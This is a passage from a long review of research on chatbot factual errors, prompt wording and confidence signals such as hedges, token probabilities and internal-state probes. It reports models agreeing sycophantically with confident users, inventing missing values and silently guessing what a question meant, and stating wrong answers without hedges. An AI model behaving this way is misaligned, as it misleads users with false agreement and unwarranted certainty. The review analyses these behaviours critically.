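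A single correct answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge when it is easy to guess. One question in *HACK* is which ocean contains the Java Trench. There are only five oceans, so a model could easily guess "Indian Ocean". It is much less likely to answer "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" without having learned something about him. Even that answer could come from a model that has learned who led Britain in those years, but not in what order.

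## How users phrase questions, and errors in deployed chatbots

Chatbot users state their beliefs, ask for short answers, and leave out details that a question needs, but they seldom shuffle answer options or tell stories about students who need half marks. The first three habits can change a prompt's content as well as its wording, so the errors they cause are not always a sign of prompt sensitivity.

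### Confident users and requests for brevity

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One test presented false or unsupported claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, conspiracy theories and urban legends. An unsure user might begin "Could it be true that", a confident one "Many people seem to agree that", and a very confident one "I firmly believe that". A response passed if it rejected the claim, expressed uncertainty or declined to discuss the subject.

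Ten models did significantly worse when the user sounded confident or very confident, with pass rates falling by up to 15%. The models tended to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

Another test used 876 prompts based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One prompt asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won an election. The paper's example of a failed answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders. About half the prompts included an instruction to be brief, such as "in a few words". These instructions lowered pass rates by up to 20%, and the drop was significant for 11 models.

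| | Worse when told to be brief | No significant change when told to be brief |
|---|---|---|
| Worse with confident users | DeepSeek V3 (0324), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max |
| No significant change with confident users | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

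Six models did worse in both tests. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, the expected number would be about 6.5 (10 × 11 / 17), so a model's response to a confident user seems to predict little about how it handles a request for brevity.

The models with no significant change may still have a weakness that the test was too small to detect. The test gave each model about 227 unsure prompts and 353 confident or very confident ones. With a pass rate near 80%, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

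Some of the very confident prompts also add false evidence. In one, the user attributes the claim to friends who are research scientists at prestigious universities, and in another, the user says all scientists now agree. Agreeing with the claim is still an error, but a model with little information about an obscure subject might reasonably give such testimony some weight. The test doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of the supposed evidence.

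Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brief answers leave too little room to explain why a claim is false. This is plausible, though a model could avoid repeating the claim with an answer as short as "None" or "I don't know." The result is also narrower than a loss of factual accuracy, because the test measures how often models repeat a particular false story. If a question was reasonable in itself, any answer except the satirical one passed, even if it was wrong.

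The three models that judged the responses (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were also among the 17 tested. All 17 now have successors, and the researchers excluded reasoning models, so the size of these effects in current chatbots is uncertain.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, found a similar link between short answers and errors when it tested models on questions about public services. When the prompt included examples to follow, the models wrote less and became less accurate. But the examples may have lowered accuracy in some way other than shortening the answers, since the institute also found that the examples drew the models towards information that the government's website did not support.

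Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested three small models that answer questions about images and found that hallucination did not rise steadily as prompts became more forceful. They removed the detail needed to answer each question, such as the hands of a clock, so any specific answer had to be invented. The prompts ranged from neutral requests to rigid demands and abuse. In the paper's illustration, a strict answer format led a model to invent the number on an unreadable access card, while an abusive prompt led it to refuse.

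### Features of questions that go wrong

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, compared questions that models answer well with those they answer badly, rather than rewriting prompts to apply pressure. The study's 369,837 queries come from 13 question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, not from records of chatbot use, although the paper describes them as "real-world".

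A language model labeled each question for features that can confuse human readers. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. The researchers decided whether an answer was a hallucination using a weighted sum of a model judge's verdict (0.6) and two measures of word overlap (0.3 and 0.1), with a cutoff of 0.5. The overlap measures can never change the result, because together they add at most 0.4, while the judge's verdict adds either 0.6 or nothing.

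A question was "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. The researchers estimated how each feature was associated with these categories, holding the other features constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio above 1 means that questions with the feature tended to fall into riskier categories.

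| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specificity | 2.38 |
| Has complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Contains a negation | 1.36 |
| Uses words such as "it" that refer to something else | 1.24 |
| Contains rare words | 1.10 |
| States the user's intention | 0.85 |
| Can be answered | 0.33 |

Suppose a specific question has a 20% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.25. An unspecific question with otherwise the same features has odds of 0.25 × 2.38 = 0.595, or a probability of about 37%.

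Vague wording may not have caused this difference, because unspecific questions may also ask about more obscure facts or have less reliable reference answers. Watson and colleagues partly address this by comparing questions with similar recorded features, and the association with specificity remains. But they can't adjust for features they didn't record, such as how often each fact occurred in GPT-4o's training data.

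Differences between datasets can also distort the odds ratios above, which aren't adjusted for dataset. The main associations had the same direction when the researchers did adjust for it, but the results for length are harder to interpret. Longer questions were less likely to be risky overall, yet among questions that required a free-form answer, risk rose with length. The overall result probably reflects which datasets contain long questions more than the effect of length itself.

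The strong result for answerability is partly a matter of definition, because a model can avoid giving a wrong answer to an unanswerable question only by declining to answer. The researchers acknowledge that answerable and unanswerable questions differed too much in other ways for them to estimate a causal effect.

Questions with rare words had an odds ratio for hallucination of only 1.10, which suggests that unusual vocabulary is not a major cause. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs cause hallucination, since a question made entirely of common words can still be a very uncommon sentence or ask about something the training data hardly mention.

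The paper recommends adding a time, place or name to vague questions and stating the purpose of the request. This advice is sensible, but the study doesn't test it. The study also uses paraphrases without measuring prompt sensitivity. GPT-4o answered with sampling on, and a question with a 10% chance of error on each attempt has a 47% chance of at least one error in six attempts. Many borderline questions may therefore have received their label by chance rather than because of a particular wording.

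### Removing the subject of a question

An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing different questions by asking each question in two forms. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 142 factual questions. One form was complete, and the other left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

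The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and three MMLU subjects. Five open-weight models answered both forms of each question, with greedy decoding and an instruction to be accurate and concise. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

The models answered almost every complete question. When the referent was missing, they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, and answered the rest of the time. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of all prompts.

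| Outcome | Complete question | Missing referent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7 | 33.7 |

Selective risk, the error rate among attempted answers, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of all prompts that led to a wrong answer fell slightly. Users who left out the referent were therefore much less likely to get a right answer, but no more likely to get a wrong one.

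Selective risk could change because the models chose to answer different questions. To rule this out, the researchers looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both the complete question and the version without the referent. In 97 cases, the model was right only on the complete question, and in 20 it was right only on the version without the referent. The error rate on these pairs therefore rose by (97 − 20) / 469, or about 16 percentage points, when the referent was missing, so the choice of questions does not explain the increase.

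Clarification requests were similarly frequent across the five models, but errors differed more. The figures below are percentages, and "unhedged" is the share of wrong answers with no hedge.

| Model | Asked or declined | Selective risk, complete | Selective risk, missing referent | Unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1 | 41.7 | 60.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 38.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
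| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 82.5 |

Nemotron 3 Super's selective risk rose by less than 3 points and Gemma 3's by more than 18, a difference that averages over the five models don't show.

### How well hedges marked the errors

Across both kinds of question, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to identify most errors.

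The researchers summarize how well hedging separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, counting ties as half. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If every answer is simply hedged or unhedged, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568.

The researchers' own figure, which uses three levels of certainty, is 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

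The models did not reliably hedge more when they had to guess what a question referred to. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A useful response could also have stated an assumption, such as "If you mean Geronimo", but a text search found that only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions did this or mentioned the missing context.

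These figures depend on the definition of a hedge. The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but treated statements with "likely" or "generally" as plain statements. Some of the 75.3% may therefore contain a mild warning that a careful reader would notice.

### Limits of the experiment

The result on clarification depends heavily on a correction the researchers made after scoring. The two raters had usually labeled a request for the missing information as a wrong answer, though the study's rules called for a separate category. With help from an AI assistant, the researchers reviewed 468 replies and changed 247 labels, 238 of them for incomplete questions.

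Those 238 replies and one response that reached the length limit make up all 239 clarifications and refusals on incomplete questions. The original labels would therefore have shown almost no clarification. If the 238 replies had all counted as wrong answers, the selective risk on incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%. The correction follows the rules set in advance, and the researchers published every changed label, so it is probably an improvement. Still, the raters had agreed closely while making the same mistake, so agreement between raters doesn't guarantee correct labels.

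The researchers set the three reasoning models to their lowest reasoning level and turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models. Longer reasoning might help a model detect incomplete questions more often, so these rates may not apply to chatbots that normally reason before answering. The instruction to be concise may also have made the models less likely to ask for clarification or hedge.

Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the prompt did not include, so they lacked necessary information even in their complete form. With these questions excluded, selective risk still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, close to the main result. The raters could also see whether a question lacked its referent, and only 600 of the study's 5,620 responses had scores from both raters.

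The researchers had planned to repeat questions to check whether the models' answers were consistent, but they did not run this test. The study therefore can't show whether a model would have picked the same referent if asked again.

The same study included smaller tests of how answers change with what users reveal about themselves. On harmless medical questions, answers averaged 188 words for anonymous users and between 259 and 268 words for users who said they were a patient, physician or researcher. The researchers measured only length, so it's unclear whether the longer answers were more accurate.

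### Why a missing referent changes the question

Removing a referent from a question changes its meaning, because it takes away information needed to find the answer. When "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" becomes "Of which tribe was this chief?", the answer depends on which chief is meant. The lower accuracy on incomplete questions therefore isn't prompt sensitivity, and the errors aren't known-answer errors, even when the model answered the complete question correctly.

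Some of the answers marked wrong may not be false. If a model replies "Sioux" to the question about "this chief", the answer is right for Sitting Bull and wrong only because the answer key assumes Geronimo. "Apache" matches the key but could be a lucky guess. In both cases, the model's main failure is that it doesn't tell the user it chose which chief was meant. A selective risk of 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models misstated facts.

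Guessing without a warning is what one would expect if training rewards guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but the experiment doesn't test the cause. Le Jeune and colleagues saw similar behavior when models had to operate software. If a user's request left out a value the software needed, models tended to invent one instead of holding back the command. Of the changes the researchers made to these requests, leaving out a needed value lowered accuracy most.

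Few people would type "this chief" with no context, but users do leave out details they don't realize are important. Someone who asks "Do I need ID to vote?" may not know that the rules differ between parts of the United Kingdom and between elections. A chatbot that gives one rule for the whole country has assumed the missing details without telling the user.

### The same question on different days

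Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found this problem when it tested chatbots on questions about public life. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports that several models gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between the UK's four nations. Staff asked 22 questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the responses by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

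The assessors used five criteria:

- Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate.
- Transparency covers sources, stated uncertainty and the separation of fact from opinion.
- Timeliness covers whether the information is current.
- Consistency covers whether the chatbot gives essentially the same answer over time and across wordings.
- Civic responsibility covers balance on questions that matter to democracy.

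TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many of their answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. The errors often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

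Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years, so 2022 was correct until the 2025 win.

Another error came from mismatched dates. When asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from a total of 14,526 and gave 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day's arrivals. An answer like this can look well supported because it is calculated from real statistics.

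Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. His observation, which is about products that people use, agrees with what Sadi and colleagues found about hedges.

These day-to-day changes are not evidence of prompt sensitivity. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which describes the project, defines consistency to cover answers to differently worded questions, but its daily procedure repeats the same set of questions. If the wording stays the same, the differences must come from something else, such as sampling, an update to the chatbot, or different search results.

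The Prime Minister error also shows that a familiar question can have a new answer. "Who is the Prime Minister?" must be one of the most common questions about British politics. A model trained before July 2026 would have learned from many texts that give Starmer as the answer and none that give Burnham. Its information is out of date, and rewording the question would not supply the missing fact.

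A web search could supply current information, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the chatbot failed to search, found an old page or ignored a new one. Running the same test with search on and off would help. HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, does this in three-turn conversations, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than isolated questions are.

Chance can also produce large differences between answers to the same prompt. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and other researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 claims was true, repeating the identical prompt ten times. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. If the researchers had used ten paraphrases instead, they might have attributed the same split to the wording.

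The "D" in the headline comes from a score of 60%, but ChatGPT's raw accuracy was about 80%. Random guessing would get half of the true-or-false answers right, so the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement over guessing that ChatGPT achieved:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

### What an error rate counts

Other tests of deployed chatbots report higher error rates, partly because they count errors differently. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

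These figures count whole answers, so long answers have more chances to fail. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A chatbot could get nearly all its claims right and still have an error rate close to the one Forum AI reports. Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

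Short-answer tests have a different problem, which is how to count the times a model declines to answer. Sadi and colleagues' results give three quite different error rates, depending on which total the wrong answers are divided by.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Complete question | Missing referent |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| All responses that were not right | 95.8% | 50.6% |

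AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, uses the definition of hallucination rate in the last row. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, but not how often it fails. A model that gets 90 questions right, answers 9 wrongly and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that gets 20 right, answers 40 wrongly and declines 40 has a rate of 50%, though it gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

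The studies also differ in what, if anything, they changed in the prompt. Watson and colleagues paraphrased whole questions, but used the answers to sort the questions by risk, not to measure the effect of wording. Le Jeune and colleagues varied the user's tone and the requested length, while Sadi and colleagues removed information. Full Fact and Cicek's group repeated prompts word for word. A high error rate in any of these tests is a reason to check a chatbot's answers, but none of the rates measures the share of errors that better wording would have prevented.

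## Whether confidence signals warn of these errors

Readers can't rely on hedges to warn them that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, since the models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave about three quarters of their wrong answers without hedging. Software that monitors a model can use more signals. It can ask the question again, ask the model how sure it is, read the token probabilities or, if it has access to the model itself, examine the internal activations.

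### Asking again in the same words and in different ones

Repeated sampling catches guesses that vary from one sample to the next, but it misses errors that the model repeats. If one wording of the Balfour question leads a model to answer "Asquith" 90% of the time, all five of five samples will be "Asquith" 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Simhi and colleagues found that real models make errors of this kind.

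Changing a question's wording should make known-answer errors easier to catch. Cox and colleagues tested this approach with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected twelve answers per question and varied only how they divided those answers among paraphrases. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers, giving answers with similar meanings similar lists, and the researchers measured how widely the twelve lists were scattered.

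The table shows how well the scatter separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Wordings × answers to each | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B chat, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.818 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.828 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.825 |
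| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.836 |

Spreading the answers over several wordings of a question helped GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 slightly. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings (0.849) did at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording (0.835). Scores typically varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the difference between four wordings and six may be due to chance.

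Raising the temperature also improved AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, but it requires a second model or a person to write the paraphrases, and answering each question takes several times as much computation.

### Separating wording from chance

Cox and colleagues also divided the scatter into a part that comes from sampling and a part that comes from wording. They split the variance much as Romanou and colleagues did, but within a single question:

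total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages.

Suppose a model answers "Campbell-Bannerman" 90% of the time under two wordings and 30% of the time under a third, and answers "Asquith" the rest of the time. If Campbell-Bannerman counts as 1 and Asquith as 0, the overall share is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variances within the wordings are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.13. The remaining 0.08, or 38% of the total, comes from differences between wordings.

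With few answers per wording, the averages differ by chance alone. Cox and colleagues estimate that a model completely insensitive to wording would still show a share of about 17% with six answers per wording, and 50% with two. With six answers per wording on TriviaQA, the share was 34% for Llama 2's base model and 38% for its chat version. On Natural Questions, the shares were about 26% and 32%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the training that turned the base model into a chatbot made it more sensitive to wording.

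The formula behind this conclusion makes it doubtful. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds 0.0001 to the wording variance and 0.0002 to the total variance. When all twelve answers agree, both variances are zero and the share is 0.0001 / 0.0002, or 50%, so a question on which wording made no difference counts as half sensitive. If 40% of questions had unanimous answers and the rest were at the 17% expected by chance, the average share would be about 30%. A chat model may well give unanimous answers more often, because its training tends to concentrate probability on one answer, and this alone would raise its score.

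The AUROC figures are better evidence. Using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's score by 0.044 and the base model's by only 0.006. A single wording therefore measured the chat model's uncertainty less reliably. Even with six wordings, the chat model's scatter predicted errors less well than the base model's.

All three models are now old, but the method would have the same limit with newer ones. If a model wrongly answers "Asquith" under all twelve wordings, the answers don't vary, so the method misses the error. Kim and colleagues found many such persistent errors, and a monitor needs an outside source of facts to find them.

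### A score for unacknowledged sensitivity

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score for the dangerous combination of high sensitivity and little doubt:

SUA = S − λH.

S is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities for the original prompt and for its rewordings. H is the entropy of the answer probabilities for the original prompt, and λ sets how much entropy should offset a given amount of sensitivity. A positive score means that rewording the prompt changes the answer probabilities more than the model's uncertainty would suggest.

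The definition allows several measures of difference. The invented cases below use one of the simplest, total variation, with λ = 1 and two rewordings of the Balfour question. When there are only two possible answers, total variation is the change in the probability of either one.

| Case | Probability of Asquith, original | Probability of Asquith, rewordings | S | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
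| Confident error that changes | 95% | 5% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Confident error that persists | 95% | 95% and 95% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Confident right answer | 5% | 5% and 5% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Persistent toss-up | 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The score flags the error that changes with the wording, which sampling from the original prompt would probably miss. But it gives the error that persists across wordings the same score as the right answer.

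Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that a model should abstain when its score is above a chosen threshold. But the toss-up has the lowest score in the table, so this rule would let the model answer it more readily than a question it answers correctly with 95% confidence. The score measures how much doubt is missing, not how likely the model is to be wrong, so a monitor would also have to check the entropy.

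Hiremath and Hiremath also offer a theorem that is meant to connect the score to the worst error rate over all rewordings:

worst-case risk ≤ risk on the original prompt + L × SUA + κ,

where L depends on how errors are counted and κ allows for questions with several meanings. The proof first obtains a bound that contains the largest difference over all rewordings, then replaces it with the average difference. The average can be much smaller. If nine of ten rewordings change nothing and the tenth moves all the probability to another answer, the largest difference is 1 and the average is 0.1. So the bound does not follow as written.

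Even a corrected bound would give little information about confident errors, because the theorem calculates risk as if the right answer were drawn from the model's own probabilities. A model that gives the false answer "Asquith" a probability of 95% therefore has a calculated risk of only 5%.

In question-answering experiments, Hiremath and Hiremath report that their score predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for agreement between repeated samples. However, the higher figure comes from a model they trained to keep this score low, and the lower one comes from an ordinary model. The difference could therefore reflect a better warning signal or a model whose errors are easier to predict. They also don't name the models or datasets when describing the experiments, which makes the result hard to check.

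### Whether stated confidence follows the answer

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes less computation than sampling twelve answers, and anyone can do it. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how these numbers and nine other confidence measures respond to changes in language. They used four sets of short factual questions and 11 models, from 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o.

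They began by changing the instruction that asked for an answer, using ten versions such as "Answer the question as short as possible". The questions themselves stayed the same. For each question, they calculated how much the confidence varied across the versions, then defined

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the confidence.

Verbal confidence scored 0.986, so the stated number typically varied by 1 to 2 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the request for a confidence level, it scored 0.913, or a variation of nearly 9 points. The seven requests asked for a number from 0 to 1, a percentage, a score out of 10, or a phrase such as "Highly Likely". Some of the variation comes from translating phrases into numbers. The strongest phrase a model could choose was "Almost Certain", which the researchers counted as 95%, even if the model would have given 100% as a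 number.

These scores look better than they are, because the lowest possible value is about 0.5, not 0. Mistral's largest model reached that minimum on a question about the element with the symbol Ti. The model gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

The robustness score also leaves out the cases that matter most here, those in which a new wording changes the answer. Xia and colleagues compared confidence only across prompts whose answers meant the same as the default prompt's answer. With greedy decoding, that excluded 12% of the prompts on TriviaQA and 36% on PopQA, whose questions were much harder for these models. A high score therefore shows that confidence is steady when the answer is steady, but not what happens to confidence when a new wording turns a right answer into a wrong one.

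Another of their tests comes closer to this. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the model's confidence in the most common answer with its confidence in the least common one. They then subtracted the ordinary variation among answers with the same meaning from this difference and called the result sensitivity. A high value is desirable here because a change in meaning often changes whether the answer is right.

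The table gives results for five of the ten methods. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers. SAPLMA uses the numbers from the end of the answer, while P(IK) uses those from the end of the question, before the model answers.

| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, both answers right or both wrong | Sensitivity, one right and one wrong |
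|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| SAPLMA | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| P(IK) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

Verbal confidence barely changed with whether the two answers differed in correctness. If a model had answered "Asquith" instead of "Campbell-Bannerman", its stated confidence would probably have been much the same.

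The measure also ignores the sign of a change, so a large change in the wrong direction counts as high sensitivity. When asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle, Llama-3.3-70B stated a confidence of 0% in "concave", the right answer, and 100% in "convex", which counts as perfect sensitivity.

The models and methods whose confidence was most stable across equivalent answers were usually the least responsive to different ones (Kendall's τ = −0.80). Larger models did slightly better overall, but not consistently.

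### Hard questions and wrong answers

P(IK) can't depend on the answer, yet it separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on PopQA. It can do this by tracking question difficulty. Xia and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which each question has a difficulty d, every answer has a probability 1 − d of being right, and the confidence score is 1 − d. This score is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

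A confidence signal that mainly tracks question difficulty will often miss known-answer errors, because they occur on questions the model can answer. A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions may come mostly from flagging obscure ones. To measure whether a signal catches known-answer errors, a tester would need to compare right and wrong answers to the same questions.

Xia and colleagues did not test methods based on agreement between samples, since their own measures rely on several samples. Their results therefore don't contradict the gains Cox and colleagues obtained from paraphrasing. Xia and colleagues do point out that agreement-based methods could also give two different answers the same score if both occurred equally often.

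### When the number is too high or missing

A confidence score can be steady because it is always high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five prompt templates and 500 questions from each of five datasets. They studied confidence most closely in five instruction-tuned models.

The hardest dataset was MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The models had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, and only 16–29% of their answers were right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, for example, was right about 16% of the time but stated an average confidence of roughly 94%.

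Token probabilities were less misleading than the models' stated confidence, which was 25 to 60 points higher than the average probability of the chosen letter on the same questions. On the four easier datasets, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

Most of these conclusions held when the models had to state their confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32. However, the 32-point figure comes from only one template, because too few replies under the others contained a readable number.

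Whether Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score depended heavily on how the researchers asked the original question. After the model answered, they always used the same words to ask how confident it was. When the original question used one plain template, software could read a confidence score in only 0.2% of the model's replies about the sentiment of film reviews. With three other templates, the share was 94–99%.

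The software allowed only eight tokens for the reply, so a model that began with a sentence would have been cut off before it reached a number. This may explain some of the failures. Asking for a percentage raised the share of readable replies from 0.2% to 32%. Karmakar and Chatterjee show why an average over the readable replies can mislead: those replies may be only a small and unusual part of the model's answers.

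### How the calculation changes calibration

Token probabilities avoid the problem of unreadable replies, but testers still have to choose how to turn them into a confidence score. Suppose a model about to answer a four-option question gives "A" a probability of 6%, "B", "C" and "D" 2% each, and words such as "The" the remaining 88%. The raw confidence in "A" is 6%, but it becomes 6 / 12, or 50%, if the tester considers only the four permitted letters.

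Both calculations are common, and researchers often report the results under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared them using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The choice of calculation changed this error by an average of 0.149. The largest change was for Mistral-7B, whose error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with the letters alone. Published figures for two models could therefore differ only because researchers calculated confidence differently.

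Scoring errors can also make correct answers look overconfident. When the researchers told the five models to reason before answering science questions, but scored only the first character of each reply, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. That character was usually the start of a word such as "Let". Scoring the final answer in the same replies restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Any calibration figure based on the faulty scores would have counted hundreds of correct answers as confident errors.

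This audit's finding that verbal confidence is fragile is compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding that it is robust. A small change to the prompt can determine whether a model gives a readable confidence number. When the model does give one, the number often changes little, but it can be far too high.

### Reading the model's internal state

A developer can check a model's internal state for warnings that don't appear in its answer. In Xia and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA, which uses the model's state at the end of the answer, had the highest average AUROC on three of the four datasets. This suggests that a model's internal state contains information about correctness that is missing from its stated confidence.

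But the researchers had trained SAPLMA on questions from the same datasets, with answers labeled right or wrong. It may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and Wang and colleagues found that similar detectors failed when a surname strongly predicted a wrong answer. SAPLMA also reacted to trivial differences in wording. In the lens example, it gave "Concave" a confidence of 100% and "Concave lens" 7%, probably because it uses the state at the last token, which differs between the two.

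Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a default "can't answer" signal inside Claude. Recognizing a name suppresses this signal, and the model then answers. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found related internal features that distinguish names a model recognizes from names it doesn't.

This mechanism usually makes sense, because a model trained on a lot of text about someone can often answer a question about them correctly. It fails when the model recognizes the name but hasn't learned the particular fact. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes such failures as misfires of entity recognition that produce hallucinations. The error on the question about which society Sarita Adve joined could be an example. A model may recognize her name without having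 learned that fact, but nobody has traced the error to this signal.

### Whether a familiar name is a surface pattern

Name recognition resembles the spurious correlations in the training experiments. In the training data, a familiar name predicts that an answer is available, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the particular fact. In that sense, a model that answers because it recognizes a name is relying on a shortcut.

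A name is part of what the question asks, not a surface pattern such as a prompt format or a syntactic template. Replacing "Arthur Balfour" with "David Lloyd George" changes the correct answer, so a different response to the new name is not prompt sensitivity.

The known-name signal also can't easily explain why one paraphrase fails and another succeeds. All three versions of the Balfour question contain his name, so a signal that depended only on the name would be the same for each. The signal could still explain why the model gives the wrong answer without expressing doubt. Once recognition of the name has suppressed the "can't answer" signal, something else has to determine whether the model names Campbell-Bannerman or Asquith.

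Changing how the name appears would be a more interesting test. If a user misspells "Balfour" or calls him "the Prime Minister who resigned in December 1905", the correct answer stays the same, but the model may not recognize him as easily. The known-name account predicts more refusals then, even when the model can work out the answer.

### The balance between answering and declining

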